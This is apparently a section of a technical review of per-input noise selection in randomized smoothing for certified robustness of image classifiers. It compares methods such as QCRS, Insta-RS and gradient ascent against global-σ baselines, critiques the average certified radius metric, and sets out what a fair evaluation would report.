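| Image | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | σ chosen by the search | Radius at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
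| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| E | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.68 | | 0.88 |

The search chooses well for A, B and D, picks too little noise for C and loses E altogether. Its ACR of 0.88 compares with the four baselines as follows:

| Baseline | ACR, or area under the curve | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Training σ (1.00) | 0.68 | 29% higher |
| Best global σ (0.50) | 0.76 | 16% higher |
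| Envelope of the three noise levels | 0.92 | 4% lower |
| Best σ for each image | 1.02 | 14% lower |

The search still beats the envelope at radius 0.5, where it certifies four images and each global σ certifies three. At radius 0 it does worse than the envelope, because σ = 0.25 labels all five images correctly and the search labels four correctly.

Chen and colleagues mainly compare their results with those at the training σ, as do Kung and Chen, while Alfarra and colleagues compare one envelope with another. The percentages in the abstract of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* are gains over earlier per-input methods, not over a global σ. Nobody has published a true upper limit. The grid searches in these papers don't use the labels, and Kung and Chen's grid search scored lower than their own faster method.

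### Retuning one number

Chen and colleagues found that the best global σ was 0.43 for the Gaussian-augmentation network trained at σ = 0.50 and 0.90 for the MACER network trained at σ = 1.00. Some of the gain from a per-input σ could therefore come from correcting a global σ that was slightly too high.

Retuning a single global σ can explain only a little of the gain for these networks. Chen and colleagues also used their search to pick one σ for the whole test set. For both networks it returned the training σ instead of the true peak, and they describe the resulting differences as very small. They give no figures for these differences, but the per-input search raised the ACR of the Gaussian-augmentation network by 0.079.

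For two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, switching to the network with the next higher σ raises the average certified radius (ACR) more than searching for each input's noise level with Kung and Chen's QCRS. QCRS raised the ACR of the σ = 0.12 network to 0.400, but the σ = 0.25 network has 0.429 without any search. QCRS raised the ACR of the σ = 0.25 network to 0.509, but the σ = 0.50 network has 0.538 without search. Only the σ = 0.50 network, which reached 0.658 with QCRS, gained more from the search than it would from a switch to another of the three.

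On ImageNet, even the best result, QCRS's ACR of 0.805 with the σ = 0.50 network, is below the 0.875 that Sun and colleagues list for Gaussian augmentation at a global σ of 1.00. Kung and Chen left that noise level out because heavy noise affects the classes unequally. Raising σ from 0.50 to 1.00 also lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 57% to 44%, so someone who needs only small radii would still prefer the σ = 0.50 network.

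Another control compares a per-input σ with a constant σ equal to its average. This separates the benefit of distributing the noise well from the benefit of using more or less of it. Súkeník and colleagues did this in a two-dimensional toy problem, where one class is a narrow sector of a disc and the other is the rest. With an average σ of 0.6, varying σ corrected some errors near the boundary and removed the abrupt drop at the sampling cap. However, σ can vary far more in two dimensions than their theory allows for images.

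### The re-run of gradient ascent

Kung and Chen tested the gradient ascent on their three CIFAR-10 networks. The last column of the table gives the corresponding gains for Alfarra and colleagues' own networks, estimated from the area under their certified accuracy curves after 100 to 900 steps.

| Training σ | Global σ | Ascent, re-run | Gain, re-run | Gain in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
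| 0.12 | 0.270 | 0.310 | 0.040 | about 0.04 to 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.448 | 0.019 | about 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.002 | about 0.06 to 0.08 |

All of these gains are far below the published increase of 0.193, which probably combines several networks and step counts. For single networks, the two papers' results are similar at σ = 0.12 and differ most at σ = 0.50. At radius 0.5, the re-run raised the σ = 0.50 network's certified accuracy from 41% to 44%, while 100 steps in the original experiments raised it from 40% to 47%. At radius 1.0, the original ascent gained six percentage points and the re-run gained none.

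Kung and Chen attribute such differences to random sampling and slightly different settings. Random sampling is unlikely to explain a gap this large if both groups used the full test set, but the different settings could explain it.

Kung and Chen do not say how many steps they used. Between 100 and 900 steps, the estimated ACR of the original σ = 0.50 network changes by only about 0.02, so a different number in that range would not explain the gap, though far fewer than 100 steps might. The re-run took 0.89 seconds longer per image than a global σ, but the step count can't be worked out from this because the time per step depends on how many images the computer processes together.

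Kung and Chen's searches probably also started at the training σ, because they say they followed the original settings and they list each network separately.

**Architecture.** The original experiments used an 18-layer network and the re-run a 110-layer one. The deeper network had the higher ACR before any search, but QCRS still added 0.120 to it. The ascent missed most of that improvement, possibly because slopes estimated from a single noisy copy are less reliable in this network. The re-run did better on the MACER network trained at the same σ, where it raised the ACR from 0.669 to 0.702, and the original method uses eight copies per step for MACER.

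Alfarra and colleagues chose their settings on the test set. At each radius, they report the best of 27 combinations of network and step count for their method, and the best of three networks for the global σ. The extra choice helps little. Always using 100 steps would lower the best certified accuracy from 47.8% to 47.5% at radius 0.5, and from 27.6% to 26.6% at radius 1.0.

Kung and Chen also compared 20 settings for QCRS on test images. Nineteen gave an ACR between 0.615 and 0.644, so picking the best one could not have produced a gain of 0.120. But they do not report a similar comparison for the ascent. When they re-ran another competing method, which samples from two noise distributions, it scored below ordinary smoothing, and they suspect they had not set its parameters properly. The same may be true of the ascent, so their re-run of it is better evidence that the method is sensitive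 to its settings than that it cannot work.

Even the baseline varies between papers. For Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues report an ACR of 0.491, Kung and Chen report 0.538, Chen and colleagues report 0.555 on 500 images, and Sun and colleagues, who used four noisy copies of each training image, report 0.562. The 0.07 spread is as large as many of the claimed gains, so an ACR from one paper is of little use for judging a scheme in another.

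### Why ACR favours these schemes

The derivative of the certified radius with respect to p_A is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. It is about 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and more than 3,500σ at the highest p_A that 100,000 samples can certify. Below 0.5 it is zero, because the image has no certificate. The same small increase in p_A can therefore add over a thousand times as much to the ACR on an easy image as on a hard one.

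Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier, which returns the same class for every image, can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough samples. In their two-class example, even the ranking of the two classifiers depends on the sample count:

| Samples | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

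Choosing σ for each input makes the problem worse, because the radius of an easy image can then grow with σ as well. For a constant classifier, a search that allows σ up to 2.0 would choose 2.0 for every image. On ten balanced classes, with 100,000 noise samples per image, this classifier would have an accuracy of 10% but an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.76, higher than the 0.658 that QCRS achieves on CIFAR-10.

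Real searches are less extreme, but the same imbalance affects their results. Insta-RS lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' σ = 0.50 network on unaltered images by nine points. Splitting the change in ACR by radius shows that this loss reduced ACR by only 0.013, because the affected images had small radii. Larger radii on other images raised ACR by 0.092.

The training method that Sun and colleagues built around easy images also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. After 60 to 70 ordinary epochs, they discarded the training images with a low p_A and showed the network the easiest remaining ones more often. For those images, they also searched for noise of the same length that would cause an error. At σ = 1.00 on CIFAR-10, the later training used only 58% of the images but raised the ACR from 0.534 to 0.844, above the previous best of 0.815. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 51.5%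 to 42.0%.

Raising the ACR does not always lower accuracy. At σ = 0.50, discarding hard images without the other two changes raised the ACR from 0.525 to 0.627 and accuracy from 65.7% to 68.4%. Readers can tell whether accuracy rose or fell with the ACR only by checking the certified accuracies.

### Gains above and below the sampling cap

Gains at radii above the original cap come from raising the cap, which more samples or a larger global σ would also do. More samples would hardly help at radii well below the cap. The table gives the estimated share of each ACR gain that lies above the cap, assuming certified accuracy changes linearly between the published radii.

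| Search on CIFAR-10 | Training σ | Original cap | Gain in ACR | Share above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 steps | 0.12 | 0.46 | about 0.06 | more than half |
| Gradient ascent, 100 steps | 0.25 | 0.95 | about 0.05 | 30% to 50% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 steps | 0.50 | 1.90 | about 0.08 | 6% |
| Insta-RS | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.08 | 7% |
| QCRS | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Insta-RS on a MACER network | 1.00 | 3.81 | 0.04 | none |

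All the networks except the last used Gaussian augmentation. At σ = 0.12, the search mostly compensates for a noise level too low to certify useful radii. At σ = 0.50 and above, nearly all the gain comes at radii that the original σ could already certify for some images, which is stronger evidence that different images need different noise levels.

The split may also help explain the re-run. In the original experiments, the part of the gain above the cap was about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005 for the three networks, compared with total gains of 0.040, 0.019 and 0.002 in the re-run. Perhaps the re-run raised the cap but rarely gave an image a better-suited σ. The certified accuracies only partly fit this explanation, since at σ = 0.50 the re-run gained a little at radius 0.5 and nothing at 2.0.

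A better global σ could also produce a gain below the cap, so such a gain does not prove that σ has to differ between images. This is a particular concern for Alfarra and colleagues' SmoothAdv network trained at σ = 0.12, where the steady rise in σ would bring many images to about 0.3 after 900 steps. Certifying every image at σ = 0.3 would be an easy way to test how much the individual search contributed, but Alfarra and colleagues do not report this test.

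### What a fair test would report

A fair test would use one network and choose all settings, including the retuned global σ, on images outside the test set. It would report all four baselines for that network, plus the best alternative network at a global σ. Each method would use the same total number of noisy copies, including any used to search for σ.

It would also include the search with its chosen noise levels shuffled among the test images, to show how much of the gain depends on matching the noise level to the image.

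For fixed-σ methods, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, or the distribution of p_A over the test set. With a per-input σ, p_A alone is not enough, because the same p_A gives a different radius at each σ. Publishing the chosen σ, the predicted class and the vote count for every image would let readers calculate any of these measures and the radius for a smaller number of samples.

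The results should include certified accuracy at every radius for one fixed configuration, along with how many images gained a correct label and how many lost one. On 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Comparing the methods image by image gives a more precise estimate of the difference.

Finally, a fair comparison requires the same kind of guarantee on both sides, which Insta-RS, QCRS and the gradient ascent without its memory do not provide. For searches over a fixed list of noise levels, using Jeong and Shin's certificate for the largest radius would make the comparison fair. It would also shrink the gains in the table above, by an amount that nobody has yet measured.
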